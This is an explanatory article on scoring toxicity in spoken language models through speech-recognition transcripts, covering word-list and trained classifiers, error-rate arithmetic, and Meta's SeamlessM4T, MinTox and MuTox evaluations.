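# Toxicity in the output of spoken language models: scoring speech through transcripts, and what that misses

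## How speech is scored for toxicity through a transcript

A spoken language model is an AI model that generates speech in response to speech or as a continuation of a recording. Like the text models behind chatbots, it can produce insults, slurs, threats and sexual abuse. The usual way to measure how often it does so is transcript scoring, which borrows from work on written language. An evaluator plays the model a set of prompts, converts its spoken answers to text with a speech recogniser, and runs a text toxicity classifier on the transcripts. The result is normally the percentage of answers that the classifier flagged.

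Scoring speech through a transcript is a method older than most spoken language models. *DeToxy* (2021), a dataset of toxic utterances by human speakers, came with a two-step detector in which a speech recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, transcribed each utterance and a text model, BERT, gave the probability that the transcript was toxic. The method is attractive because good text classifiers exist, while good audio classifiers are scarce. But the resulting toxicity percentage depends on the recogniser and the classifier as well as on the spoken language model being tested.

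### Spoken language models and cascaded voice systems

The older way to build a voice system is to run three programs in a row. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the user's speech into text, a text language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis (text-to-speech, or TTS) reads the reply aloud. This is called a cascaded system, or cascade. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks but also lists its drawbacks. The text model gets the words without the speaker's tone or emotional state, errors compound from one stage to the next, and running several systems in series takes time.

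A spoken language model generates the speech itself, without handing the whole task to a separate text model. (The survey uses the name more loosely, and includes models that take in speech but answer only in writing. Those pose no transcription problem. When Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, tested two of them, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal, they could run a text classifier straight on the answers.)

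Language models work on sequences of discrete symbols, but sound is a continuous wave. Most spoken language models therefore use an encoder to convert the wave into speech tokens, drawn from a fixed inventory of short sounds. Phonetic tokens keep roughly what the speaker pronounced but lose much of the information about who was speaking. Codec tokens, which come from audio compression, keep far more acoustic detail. The model predicts one token at a time, and a decoder turns the finished sequence back into sound.

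Nguyen, Muller and colleagues (2024) built Meta's Spirit LM by continuing to train the text model Llama 2 on a mixture of text and speech, and they also measured its toxicity. The base version uses 501 phonetic tokens. An expressive version adds 64 pitch tokens and 100 style tokens, so that it can generate an angry sentence that sounds angry. An ordinary transcript contains nothing that corresponds to the pitch and style tokens.

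### The two places where speech recognition appears

Nguyen and colleagues compared Spirit LM with a cascade of Whisper (OpenAI's speech recogniser), Llama 2 and a synthesiser called MMS. They also used speech recognition to score the spoken output. These two uses of speech recognition are easy to confuse, but an error has different consequences in each.

In the cascade, the recogniser transcribes the user's speech. If it transcribes a question wrongly, the text model answers the wrong question, and the user hears any toxicity in that answer. The evaluation uses a recogniser to transcribe the system's answer after it has been spoken, so an error by Whisper, such as leaving out a slur, changes the score but not what the listener heard.

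The literature adds to the confusion by using "cascade" both for systems in which a text model generates the words to be spoken and for toxicity scoring that combines automatic speech recognition (ASR) with a text detector. *Seamless* (2023), Meta's report on a family of speech translation models, calls the second arrangement a "cascading system".

A cascade's reply exists as text before the synthesiser reads it out, so the evaluator can score that text directly and skip speech recognition, which isn't possible with a purely speech-based model. This scores the cascade's words more accurately, but it makes for a poor comparison with a spoken language model whose answers went through Whisper, because only the spoken language model's score then contains recognition errors.

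### What counts as toxic

Toxicity has no single definition, and classifiers use different ones. The best-known text classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API's *How it Works* describes toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive someone out of the discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, points out that the people who labelled its training data followed a looser rule. They could mark a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, while the public definition requires both.

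Studies of speech more often define toxicity with a list of categories. For *MuTox*, a dataset of labelled audio clips with a classifier of the same name, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) told annotators to look for profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, and violent or bullying language. Harmless slang did not count, nor did strong feeling about things other than people, such as "I hate this movie!"

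Definitions like these limit toxicity to offence and abuse, so it is a narrower concept than safety. Polite instructions for making a poison are not toxic under either definition. Hartmann and colleagues found papers that used Perspective's toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech or the safety of language models without acknowledging the mismatch.

Toxicity in speech can be verbal or vocal. Verbal toxicity is in the words, so a correct transcript contains it. Vocal toxicity is in the tone, the emphasis or sounds that are not words, while the words alone are harmless. Costa-jussà and colleagues had annotators record a similar distinction, between toxicity that came from specific words and toxicity that came from an effect on the listener, such as a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a veiled threat. Their example of a veiled threat, "it would be a shame if something happened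 to your family", is a borderline case. No single word in it is rude, but a transcript keeps every word and a human reader would probably catch the threat. Sarcastic delivery and wordless sexual sounds are clearer cases of vocal toxicity. For *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset with thousands of clips that are toxic only in the voice. Arora and colleagues conclude that tests based on transcripts cover only verbal toxicity.

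### From prompt to reported rate

The first step is to choose prompts. Nguyen and colleagues used a synthesised-speech version of HolisticBias, a collection of sentences that mention demographic groups. Earlier work had shown that these sentences trigger toxicity in language models, so the measured rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it. The prompts also limit which kinds of toxicity can appear. HolisticBias targets verbal toxicity, and Nguyen and colleagues left other kinds, such as toxic sarcasm, to future work.

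After the model answers aloud, evaluators often score both the prompt and the answer and count only added toxicity, the amount by which the output's toxicity exceeds the input's. They do this to measure what the model contributed. A model that repeats a slur from its prompt therefore isn't penalized, although a listener might still find the answer toxic.

Then the recogniser transcribes the answer. Tone, volume, laughter and emphasis mostly disappear here, even when every word is right. Some words will also be wrong. The standard measure of this is the word error rate (WER):

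WER = (substituted words + dropped words + inserted words) / number of words in the correct transcript

Nguyen and colleagues report a WER of 3.7% for their Whisper-based system on clean audiobook recordings, and 7.2% on a harder set from the same collection. These rates are low, but WER gives every word the same weight. If the recogniser replaces the only slur in a ten-word answer with a harmless word that sounds similar, the WER for that answer is 10%, but all of the toxicity is lost. The recogniser can also write an offensive word that nobody spoke. Even when WER is low, many transcripts can contain errors. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) had people check automatic transcripts of English and Spanish clips against the audio, and 21% of the transcripts contained a mistake.

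Recognition quality varies by language, as *Seamless* notes, and studies may use different recognisers for different languages. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) used a medium-sized Whisper model for English and a larger one for all other languages. In such a study, a difference in measured toxicity between languages could come from the translation system, Whisper, or the classifier.

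The transcript then goes to one of two kinds of classifier. The first is a word list, which flags any transcript that contains one of its entries. The usual list is ETOX, which covers 200 languages. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) proposed using it on speech transcripts, a method called ASR-ETOX. Anyone can inspect a word list to see why it flagged a sentence. But it misses abuse that uses no listed word, and it flags innocent uses of words that also have a vulgar meaning. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that ETOX detected profanity well but hate speech and violent language poorly.

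The alternative is a trained network, which learns from examples labelled by people and returns a score for the whole sentence. Detoxify, trained largely on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, is a common choice. MuTox is another, and it accepts either audio or text; when run on a transcript, it is called ASR-MuTox. A trained network can detect abuse that no word list would contain, but it also learns misleading patterns from its training data. Abusive comments online often mention minorities, so networks learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests.

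A less obvious problem with trained networks is that they change. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although the models' outputs were the same. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, according to Hartmann and colleagues. In English that is around ninety words, so it would not have scored an insult near the end of a long spoken answer. The service stays active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to recompute a Perspective score.

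The evaluator sets a threshold to decide which scores count as toxic. For a word list the threshold is usually one match, but for a network the evaluator has to choose a number. Bell and colleagues tuned their thresholds separately for each language, on data set aside for the purpose, until each network matched the precision of ETOX. Hartmann and colleagues report that most users of Perspective choose an ad hoc threshold, even though the score does not correspond to how severe or how common toxicity is.

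Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as adding toxicity when its MuTox score exceeded the prompt's by more than 0.7. If the scores run from 0 to 1, no answer to a prompt that scores 0.3 or higher can count, however toxic it is.

Finally, the evaluator reports the fraction of all answers that were flagged. An answer with one mild swear word counts the same as an answer that is abusive from start to finish.

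### How to describe a classifier's errors

Testing a classifier requires items that people have already labelled as toxic or harmless. Four measures recur in this field:

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of toxic items that the classifier flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are toxic.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Some papers give specificity instead, which is 1 minus the false positive rate.
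- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

AUC is useful for comparing classifiers, but a reported toxicity rate is calculated at one threshold, and AUC does not determine recall or the false positive rate at that threshold.

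A classifier's precision depends on how common toxicity is in the data, so precision measured on one dataset may not hold on another. About 16% of the English clips that Costa-jussà and colleagues labelled were toxic, partly because they had searched for toxic clips. If a hypothetical classifier had a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, about 90% of its flags would be correct on data with 16% toxicity. On data with 2% toxicity, about half would be correct.

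### What the observed rate measures

Let p be the true share of toxic answers, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Toxic answers make up a share p of the total, and the method flags a fraction r of them, which contributes p·r. Harmless answers make up the remaining 1 − p, and the method flags a fraction f of those by mistake. So:

observed rate = p·r + (1 − p)·f

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for language models that grade other models' answers, and it holds for any yes-or-no test. In transcript scoring, r and f describe the recogniser and classifier combined. A slur that Whisper drops counts as a miss, even if the classifier would have flagged it in a correct transcript. If p is meant to include vocal toxicity, that also limits r: if a fifth of the toxic answers were toxic only in the voice, recall would be 0.8 even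 with a perfect transcript and a perfect text classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues report that only 1% to 4% of spoken answers had added toxicity, depending on the system and the classifier. At rates this low, a modest false positive rate can account for much of the total. In an example with invented numbers, systems A and B each give 10,000 answers, and the false positive rate is 1% for both.

| Invented example | True toxic rate (p) | Recall (r) | Toxic answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Observed rate |
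|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 0.5 | 100 of 200 | 98 | 1.98% |
| System B | 3% | 0.5 | 150 of 300 | 97 | 2.47% |
| System B, poorly transcribed | 3% | 0.2 | 60 of 300 | 97 | 1.57% |

System A's observed rate is almost exactly right only because two errors happen to cancel. The method missed half of the toxic answers, and about half of its flags are false. Anyone reading the flagged answers to see what the model gets wrong would find about half of them harmless.

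System B's true toxicity rate is one percentage point higher than A's, but the observed rates differ by only 0.49 points. When r and f are the same for both systems, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by r − f, which here is 0.49. The order of the two systems is still correct.

The last row shows what happens if the recogniser transcribes B's speech less accurately, perhaps because B mumbles or speaks with more emotion, and recall falls to 0.2. B then scores 1.57% and looks safer than A. With these numbers, the ranking flips when B's recall drops below about 0.34. A cascade with a clear synthetic voice and a spoken language model with a more expressive one could plausibly differ in this way, and readers couldn't tell from the published percentages alone.

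In principle one can undo the distortion. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 method for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for language models used as judges, with recall and specificity estimated from a sample that people have labelled. For spoken answers, those people would have to listen to the audio, since labels based on the transcript would repeat the recogniser's mistakes.

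The correction fails in some cases where it would be most useful. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate turns negative if the observed rate is lower than the false positive rate. In the example, an observed rate of 0.8% would imply a true rate of about −0.4%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined an automated judge with a recall of roughly 0.2, concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate. When r − f is small, dividing by it also magnifies every error in the estimates of r and f.

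It is safer to estimate r and f separately for each system, using a human-labelled sample of its answers, than to estimate them once and reuse them. Fiedler tested reuse on judges that marked answers to exam questions. On biology questions, r − f for one judge was 0.38 when it graded one model's answers and 0.09 when it graded another's. Correcting both models' scores with shared figures could give a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations where the judge's quality differed enough between the models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. Human labelling is expensive, however, so labelling a sample for each system gives up much of the saving that made an automatic method attractive.

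## SeamlessM4T: counting toxic words in translated speech

The form of transcript scoring that researchers later applied to spoken language models comes from machine translation. In 2023 Meta released SeamlessM4T, a single model that translates speech from about 100 languages into spoken English, and spoken English into 35 other languages. Its developers wanted to know how often it inserted insults or obscenities that the speaker never said. The paper *SeamlessM4T* treats this as a critical error that could lead users to distrust a translation system.

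BLEU, a standard score for written translation, measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. To apply it to speech, SeamlessM4T uses ASR-BLEU, which transcribes the spoken translation and computes BLEU on the transcript. ASR-ETOX copies this design and uses the same Whisper models, but runs ETOX on the transcript instead.

### Matching words and counting additions

ETOX uses the Toxicity-200 word lists, which Meta built for an earlier text translation project. The lists contain profanities, common insults, pornographic terms, hate speech and some words for body parts. According to *No Language Left Behind* (2022), professional translators worked from an English list and could add terms specific to a culture. The average list has 271 entries, but half of the lists have 143 or fewer.

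*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule that counts a sentence as toxic if it contains at least one match from the word list. An entry matches only if spaces, punctuation or the edges of the sentence surround it, so "ass" does not match "bass" or "assistant".

The SeamlessM4T team checked for added toxicity one utterance at a time, by comparing the matches in the input and the output. If a translation replaces a mild listed word with a much worse one, the count stays the same, so the method records nothing. It also doesn't count toxicity that a translation leaves out. When Meta employees tried to provoke serious errors in the model's second version for *Seamless*, toxicity errors were the most frequent kind. Only about a quarter of these added toxicity, while 48% removed it and the rest changed its intensity. In *Omnilingual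 MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) still defend the focus on additions because, in their experience, users mind added toxicity more than deleted toxicity.

In 2022 and 2023, the main argument for word lists was language coverage. ETOX covered 200 languages, while trained classifiers existed only for English and a few others. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues also argued that a list is transparent, which makes its biases easier to see.

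### Two test sets

FLEURS contains recordings of the same sentences in 102 languages. The sentences come from a text benchmark and are fairly formal, so they give a translation model few occasions to produce an insult.

HolisticBias is meant to be a harder test. It combines 26 templates, 30 nouns and more than 600 descriptors across 13 demographic axes, such as ability, religion and body type. For example, the template "I am a [noun phrase]", the descriptor "disabled" and the noun "parent" give "I am a disabled parent." The combinations produce over 472,000 English sentences. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues ran ETOX on the English originals and found no toxicity, so any match in a translation counts as added toxicity.

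HolisticBias existed only as text, so the SeamlessM4T team used an English synthesiser to turn it into speech. The synthesiser converted each sentence to phonemes, then to a spectrogram, then to a sound wave. This synthetic speech tests how the model handles the words, without the noise and hesitation of real speakers.

### What SeamlessM4T scored

The table gives the share of sentences with added toxicity, averaged across languages. ETOX scored text output directly and speech output through Whisper.

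| Test set and direction | Output | SeamlessM4T | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, into English | Text | 0.11% | 0.31% (Whisper) |
| FLEURS, into English | Speech | 0.12% | 0.27% (Whisper, then YourTTS) |
| FLEURS, from English | Text | 0.21% | 0.31% (Whisper, then NLLB) |
| FLEURS, from English | Speech | 0.16% | None |
| HolisticBias, from English | Text | 0.19% | 0.29% (Whisper, then NLLB) |
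| HolisticBias, from English | Speech | 0.13% | None |

(The paper prints the two rates for Whisper and NLLB as "31%" and "29%". These must be misprints. It also reports that SeamlessM4T cut the HolisticBias rate by 34%, and 0.19% is about a third lower than 0.29%.)

Only one row compares two systems' spoken output. Its baseline is a cascade in which Whisper translated the speech into English text and YourTTS, a synthesiser, converted that text to speech. On the languages that both systems cover, SeamlessM4T added 62% less toxicity than the cascade. A recogniser transcribed both systems' speech, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it covers only English output.

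Team members then checked the flagged items by hand. On HolisticBias, 97% to 98% of the flags were correct. On FLEURS, only about 16% of the flags on SeamlessM4T's text translations from English were correct. The text scores in the table are almost the same, at 0.19% for HolisticBias and 0.21% for FLEURS, but the confirmed toxicity is roughly 0.18% for HolisticBias and 0.03% for FLEURS.

The share of correct flags also differed between systems. For text translated into English, 80% of the flags on Whisper's output were correct, but only 42% of those on SeamlessM4T's were. Whisper's output also had twice as many flags, so it had nearly four times as many confirmed toxic items. The raw score therefore understated SeamlessM4T's advantage here. None of these checks covered toxicity that ETOX had missed.

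When SeamlessM4T translated out of English, its speech scored lower for toxicity than its text. The team suspected that transcription was hiding toxic words. In Catalan, for example, the transcripts usually contained "mereda", which ETOX doesn't list, in place of "merda" ("shit"). Differences in language coverage may also explain some of the gap. The model produces text in 95 languages besides English but speech in only 35 of them, so the two averages probably cover different sets of languages.

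### Differences between languages and groups

On HolisticBias, the rate of added toxicity was highest for the "nonce" axis, which consists of nonsense descriptors, at 0.79% in text and 0.46% in speech. Sexual orientation came next, at 0.62% and 0.35%. The high rate for nonsense words suggests that much added toxicity comes from mistranslating unfamiliar words rather than from hostility toward a group in the training data.

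The 2022 text study supports this. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues translated HolisticBias into 164 languages with one of Meta's text models and traced each toxic word back to the source sentence. In about three quarters of the toxic sentences, the word corresponded to the descriptor. For instance, the model translated "gangly" as a Catalan word for "bastard". In other cases the toxic word matched nothing in the source, as when the French translation of "I love being chubby" included an unrelated vulgar noun.

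In some languages, most of the toxic sentences concerned one axis. In SeamlessM4T's translations, 94% of the toxic sentences in Kyrgyz concerned the "cultural" axis and 80% of those in Bengali concerned socio-economic status. This concentration is likely because each descriptor appears in about 780 test sentences on average, so one bad translation can produce hundreds of matches. In the text study, mistranslations of "queer" alone accounted for 374 toxic sentences in Kinyarwanda but only 24 in Catalan. A few mistranslated words may therefore explain a large difference between two languages.

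The text study reported rates from 0% to 5% across languages, but the upper limit is partly artificial because the researchers had removed every language above 5%, judging its word list to be faulty.

### What a word list gets wrong

The most visible errors come from listed words that also have a harmless sense. Native speakers in the text study reviewed every flagged HolisticBias sentence in several languages. All 1,827 flags were correct in Spanish, as were all but one of 898 in French. But 36% of 1,192 flags were wrong in Western Persian, as were 29 of 49 in Simplified Chinese. Because error rates vary this much, a ranking of languages by added toxicity partly reflects how accurate their word lists are.

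It is harder to find out how many insults the lists miss. The same reviewers checked samples of unflagged sentences and found added toxicity in fewer than 3% of them in every language. However, their instructions were to count only variants of words already on the list, such as a missing plural, and to ignore sentences they found offensive for any other reason. The 3% figure therefore excludes insults built from ordinary words. When Meta later tested ASR-ETOX on human speech in 19 languages, its average recall was only 0.19.

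Languages without clear word boundaries cause a different problem, because the matching rule depends on those boundaries. The text study dropped 27 languages for this reason, including Thai, Hindi and Bengali. For languages without spaces, SeamlessM4T used software to cut the text into short fragments and matched those instead. But a fragment can be toxic when the whole word is not. For example, "assigned" can yield "ass", depending on where the software cuts. SeamlessM4T still excluded Igbo, Burmese, Nepali and Assamese, because ETOX flagged far too much in them.

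Transcribing speech can create false detections of toxicity, and it can also expose toxic words that ETOX missed in the text output. Whisper once joined two parts of a harmless Catalan phrase about an upper-class mother into an obscenity. In another case, the model's text output misspelled a Catalan word for "imbecile", so ETOX missed it. ETOX caught the word in the transcript of the spoken version, where it was spelled correctly. Such a mismatch makes speech look more toxic than text even without a recognition error.

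### MinTox and the problem of scoring with the same list

Later in 2023 Meta researchers published a method for reducing added toxicity, called MinTox, in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*. It works while the model is running and needs no retraining:

1. The model translates the input as usual.
2. ETOX checks the translation. If it finds nothing, the user gets that translation.
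3. If ETOX finds a toxic word, it checks the input too. If the input is also toxic, the translation stands.
4. If the input is clean, the model translates again with the detected word banned.

A translation model normally builds several candidate sentences in parallel and keeps the best. The ban removes any candidate that contains the word. It can apply to spoken output because SeamlessM4T first generates a text translation, then converts it into speech units and then into sound.

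On HolisticBias, MinTox cut added toxicity in text from 0.231% to 0.031%, and in speech from 0.144% to 0.073%. These averages include only languages with some added toxicity, so they are higher than the ones above. The smaller reduction in speech has at least two possible causes. The later stages of the model can change a word after MinTox has applied its ban, and Whisper can transcribe toxic words that were not spoken.

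MinTox uses ETOX to select the words it bans, and ETOX also measures the result, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. A model could score better by switching to insults that are not on ETOX's list, and this sometimes happened. When MinTox banned the Catalan word for "idiot" in a sentence about a grandmother, the model called her a donkey instead. In a Russian text translation, the model repeated the banned word with a different case ending that was not on the list.

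A manual check suggests that such evasions were rare. Native speakers of Catalan and Spanish, who also co-wrote the paper, read the text translations that ETOX had flagged before the fix. In Spanish, they found 826 toxic translations beforehand and 76 afterwards, including 17 that ETOX no longer caught. The true reduction was therefore about 91%, against 93% according to ETOX. The Catalan figures were similar. The check did not include sentences that ETOX had not originally flagged.

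*Seamless* also evaluated MinTox with a second detector, MuTox, applied directly to the audio. The table shows added toxicity in spoken output for both versions of the model.

| Test set and direction | Detector | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 with MinTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, into English | ASR-ETOX | 0.15% | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| FLEURS, into English | MuTox | 0.37% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
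| FLEURS, from English | ASR-ETOX | 0.29% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| FLEURS, from English | MuTox | 0.22% | 0.26% | 0.24% |
| HolisticBias, from English | ASR-ETOX | 0.12% | 0.14% | 0.06% |
| HolisticBias, from English | MuTox | 3.88% | 3.46% | 3.44% |

On HolisticBias, MinTox more than halved the ASR-ETOX rate but reduced the MuTox rate by less than 1%. Without MinTox, MuTox flagged about 25 times as many sentences as ASR-ETOX, so its rate would have dropped only slightly even if every removal had counted under both metrics. The small drop is therefore compatible with a real improvement. The results do show that a large percentage reduction in ETOX can remove only a small share of what another detector flags as toxic.

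In all three spoken tests, the two detectors give opposite results on whether version 1 or version 2 added more toxicity, so someone choosing the less toxic version would pick a different one depending on the detector. The differences are small and the averages cover different languages, so neither detector is clearly wrong.

Filtering training data, like banning words during generation, can rely on the same word lists later used to measure toxicity. In *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2024) used their list-based detectors to remove sentence pairs in which one side had at least two more toxic items than the other. In a trial on ten translation directions, added toxicity fell by 5% according to ETOX. Translation quality also rose by 5%, which is better evidence that the filter removed bad data because the quality score doesn't depend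 on the lists.

### Later use of the metric

Meta kept using ASR-ETOX for a while. *Seamless* reported ASR-ETOX scores at the end of 2023, and Nguyen and colleagues later applied the metric to Spirit LM.

By 2026 Meta's translation researchers still measured added toxicity but had replaced the word lists. Alastruey and colleagues used OmniTOX, a trained classifier descended from MuTox, for a text translation system that covers 1,600 languages. It compares the toxicity scores of source and translation after subtracting the average score for harmless sentences in each language. Without this step, translations into a language that the classifier tends to score highly would appear to add toxicity even when they didn't.

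OmniTOX nominally covers at least as many languages as the word lists, but Alastruey and colleagues could test its accuracy in only 30. Users also can't inspect it, as they can a word list, to see why it flagged a sentence. It flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations from each system tested, including the older NLLB model. The test sentences were harmless ones by professional writers, and the researchers acknowledge that such material may rarely trigger added toxicity.

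## MuTox: comparing a classifier of sound with classifiers of transcripts

OmniTOX descends from MuTox, which Meta's researchers built in 2023 to score speech without transcribing it first. *Seamless* gives two reasons for wanting such a classifier: it doesn't depend on a speech recogniser, and it might pick up toxicity in a speaker's intonation or emotion. Because MuTox also accepts text, the researchers could compare its scores for the audio and transcript of the same clip.

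### The dataset

Costa-jussà and colleagues had native speakers label 20,000 clips in English, 20,000 in Spanish and about 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Some clips came from Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud, and the rest from speech Meta had collected from the web. The clips last 2 to 8 seconds, because annotators struggled to understand shorter ones and longer ones held too much to judge at once.

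Annotators first decided whether a clip was toxic, then marked the cause, which could be particular words, the voice or a veiled threat. To speed up the work, the researchers pointed the annotators to ETOX's word lists. That may have biased the labels toward toxicity in the words.

In Spanish, 19% of clips were toxic, a slightly larger share than in English, but some other languages have very few. The English test set contains 486 toxic clips, the Bengali set 38 and the Catalan set 43.

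### The classifier

MuTox has two parts. The larger is SONAR, an existing set of encoders that turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings, whatever their language and whether they are written or spoken. The other is a small network of three feed-forward layers, with about 600,000 parameters, that turns the embedding into a toxicity score.

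Because all languages share one embedding space, the small network can score languages with no labelled examples in its training data. When Costa-jussà and colleagues trained it on only English and Spanish, its average AUC on audio in the other 28 languages was 0.77. Training on all 30 languages helped only slightly.

SONAR's speech encoders learn to give a recording nearly the same embedding as the matching text, so they mostly preserve what the words mean. Much of the tone may be lost before the embedding reaches MuTox's toxicity network. MuTox is therefore a weak test of what a classifier could learn from the voice, even though it skips the transcript.

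### Sound against transcripts

Whisper-large-v2 transcribed the test clips for the comparison. The table shows AUC for MuTox trained on all languages and for Detoxify in the languages it covers.

| Language | Toxic clips in test set | MuTox, from sound | ASR-MuTox, from transcripts | Detoxify, from transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 486 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| French | 124 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
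| Dutch | 174 | 0.87 | 0.76 | Not covered |
| Average, 7 Detoxify languages | | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Average, all 30 languages | | 0.79 | 0.80 | |

The overall averages are almost equal. Classifying transcripts worked better in 19 languages and classifying sound in nine, with two ties, but the gap in AUC was 0.03 or less in 21 of the 30 languages. English is one of the exceptions. MuTox's AUC in English is 0.63, which is closer to guessing than to its scores in most other languages.

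Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that MuTox performs on par with the strongest transcript-based systems. On the seven languages that Detoxify covers, this is true of MuTox run on transcripts, but MuTox run on sound is 0.04 behind Detoxify. They also say in their abstract that MuTox doubles the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of ETOX. That result, an F1 of 0.38 against 0.19 for ETOX, also comes from MuTox run on transcripts.

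The English gap looks even wider at a single threshold. ETOX, a word list, had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.31. At the same precision, MuTox had a recall of 0.67 from transcripts but only 0.23 from sound, so the direct audio classifier found fewer toxic clips than the word list did. In most other languages, ETOX's precision was below 0.3, but the researchers still set MuTox's thresholds to give a precision of 0.3, which makes the comparison harder for MuTox.

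At a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.40, a classifier finds 67% of the 486 toxic English clips but also flags roughly 490 of the 2,432 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 20%. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same for a spoken language model with 2% toxic answers, the classifier would flag 21% of its answers. The false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary harmless speech, since another classifier had already mistaken many of the harmless clips in this test for toxic ones. Even so, a threshold that looks reasonable on MuTox data could be useless for measuring a model that is rarely toxic.

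Recall is also unstable in languages with few toxic clips. In Hebrew, ASR-MuTox had a recall of 0.03 on a development set with 30 toxic clips and 0.70 on the test set with 60.

### Classifiers that disagree

Costa-jussà and colleagues also measured how strongly the scores of different classifiers correlate, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.79 between MuTox on sound and MuTox on transcripts, and 0.49 between MuTox on transcripts and Detoxify, which also works from transcripts. ETOX correlated weakly with MuTox, at 0.06 when MuTox worked from sound and 0.12 when it worked from transcripts.

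This is partly because ETOX detects listed words while the other classifiers give a graded score, which limits how high the correlation can go. But the figures suggest that the choice of classifier affects the result more than the choice between sound and transcript. They also make it less surprising that ETOX and MuTox gave different results for which version of SeamlessM4T added more toxicity.

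ETOX's flags depend heavily on a few words. In the English clips it matched 110 terms, of which 59 had a precision above 0.4. "Stupid" and "fool" produced many flags but few correct ones, perhaps because native speakers often consider them too mild to be toxic. Variants of two common swear words had a precision above 0.8 and accounted for a considerable share of the toxic clips that ETOX found.

### Why languages differ

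Costa-jussà and colleagues say it is unclear why classifying sound works better in some languages and classifying transcripts works better in others. They guess that pronunciation and spelling have a more complex relationship in some languages, which makes transcripts worse. This is plausible in general but doesn't seem enough to explain the Dutch result. *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take in audio and answer in text, reports that Whisper's word error rate is 9.3% on Dutch audiobooks and 8.3% on French ones. Yet classifying sound beat classifying transcripts by 0.11 in Dutch and not at all in French.

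The encoders may also matter. SONAR has a separate speech encoder for each language, and a good Dutch one would raise the sound score without changing the transcript score. Dutch training labels can't be the main cause, because the sound score was already 0.10 higher when MuTox had been trained only on English and Spanish. For English, the training data included almost 22,000 written comments from Jigsaw, which probably helped most when the input was English text. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

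An earlier version of the experiment, in *Seamless*, had the opposite order, with averages of 0.79 from sound and 0.78 from transcripts. The paper's text gives the number of languages as 21, but its tables list 19. The lead for sound depends on Korean and Thai, which had only 16 and 15 toxic test clips. Without them, both averages are about 0.79. The later paper dropped these two languages and added others, so the change in order is weak evidence about the classifier.

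For English, *Seamless* reported AUCs of 0.64 from sound and 0.76 from transcripts, close to those in the later paper. But recall from transcripts at a precision of 0.40 was 0.49 in *Seamless* and 0.67 in the later paper. Two versions of a classifier with nearly the same AUC can therefore find quite different numbers of toxic clips.

### Text classifiers chose the clips

Toxic speech is rare, so annotators would have found very little of it in random clips. For English and Spanish, the researchers ran Detoxify on transcripts and sampled clips across its categories of toxicity. They then added clean clips, whose Detoxify scores were all below 0.5. For the other languages, they looked for about 2,500 likely toxic clips with ETOX and Detoxify, and chose the rest of the 4,000 at random. Where Detoxify didn't cover a language, they ran it on the English text paired with the clip.

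If someone says "well done" with obvious contempt, Detoxify would give the transcript a low score, so the clip could enter the dataset only as a supposedly clean example or by chance. Vocal toxicity is therefore probably under-represented in MuTox. This favours transcript classifiers in the comparison, because there are few clips on which detecting tone would help.

Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may be biased toward toxicity in text, but argue that using different classifiers and thresholds reduces the bias. This may reduce bias among kinds of verbal toxicity, but both classifiers take text as input, so combining them doesn't add clips that are toxic only in the voice.

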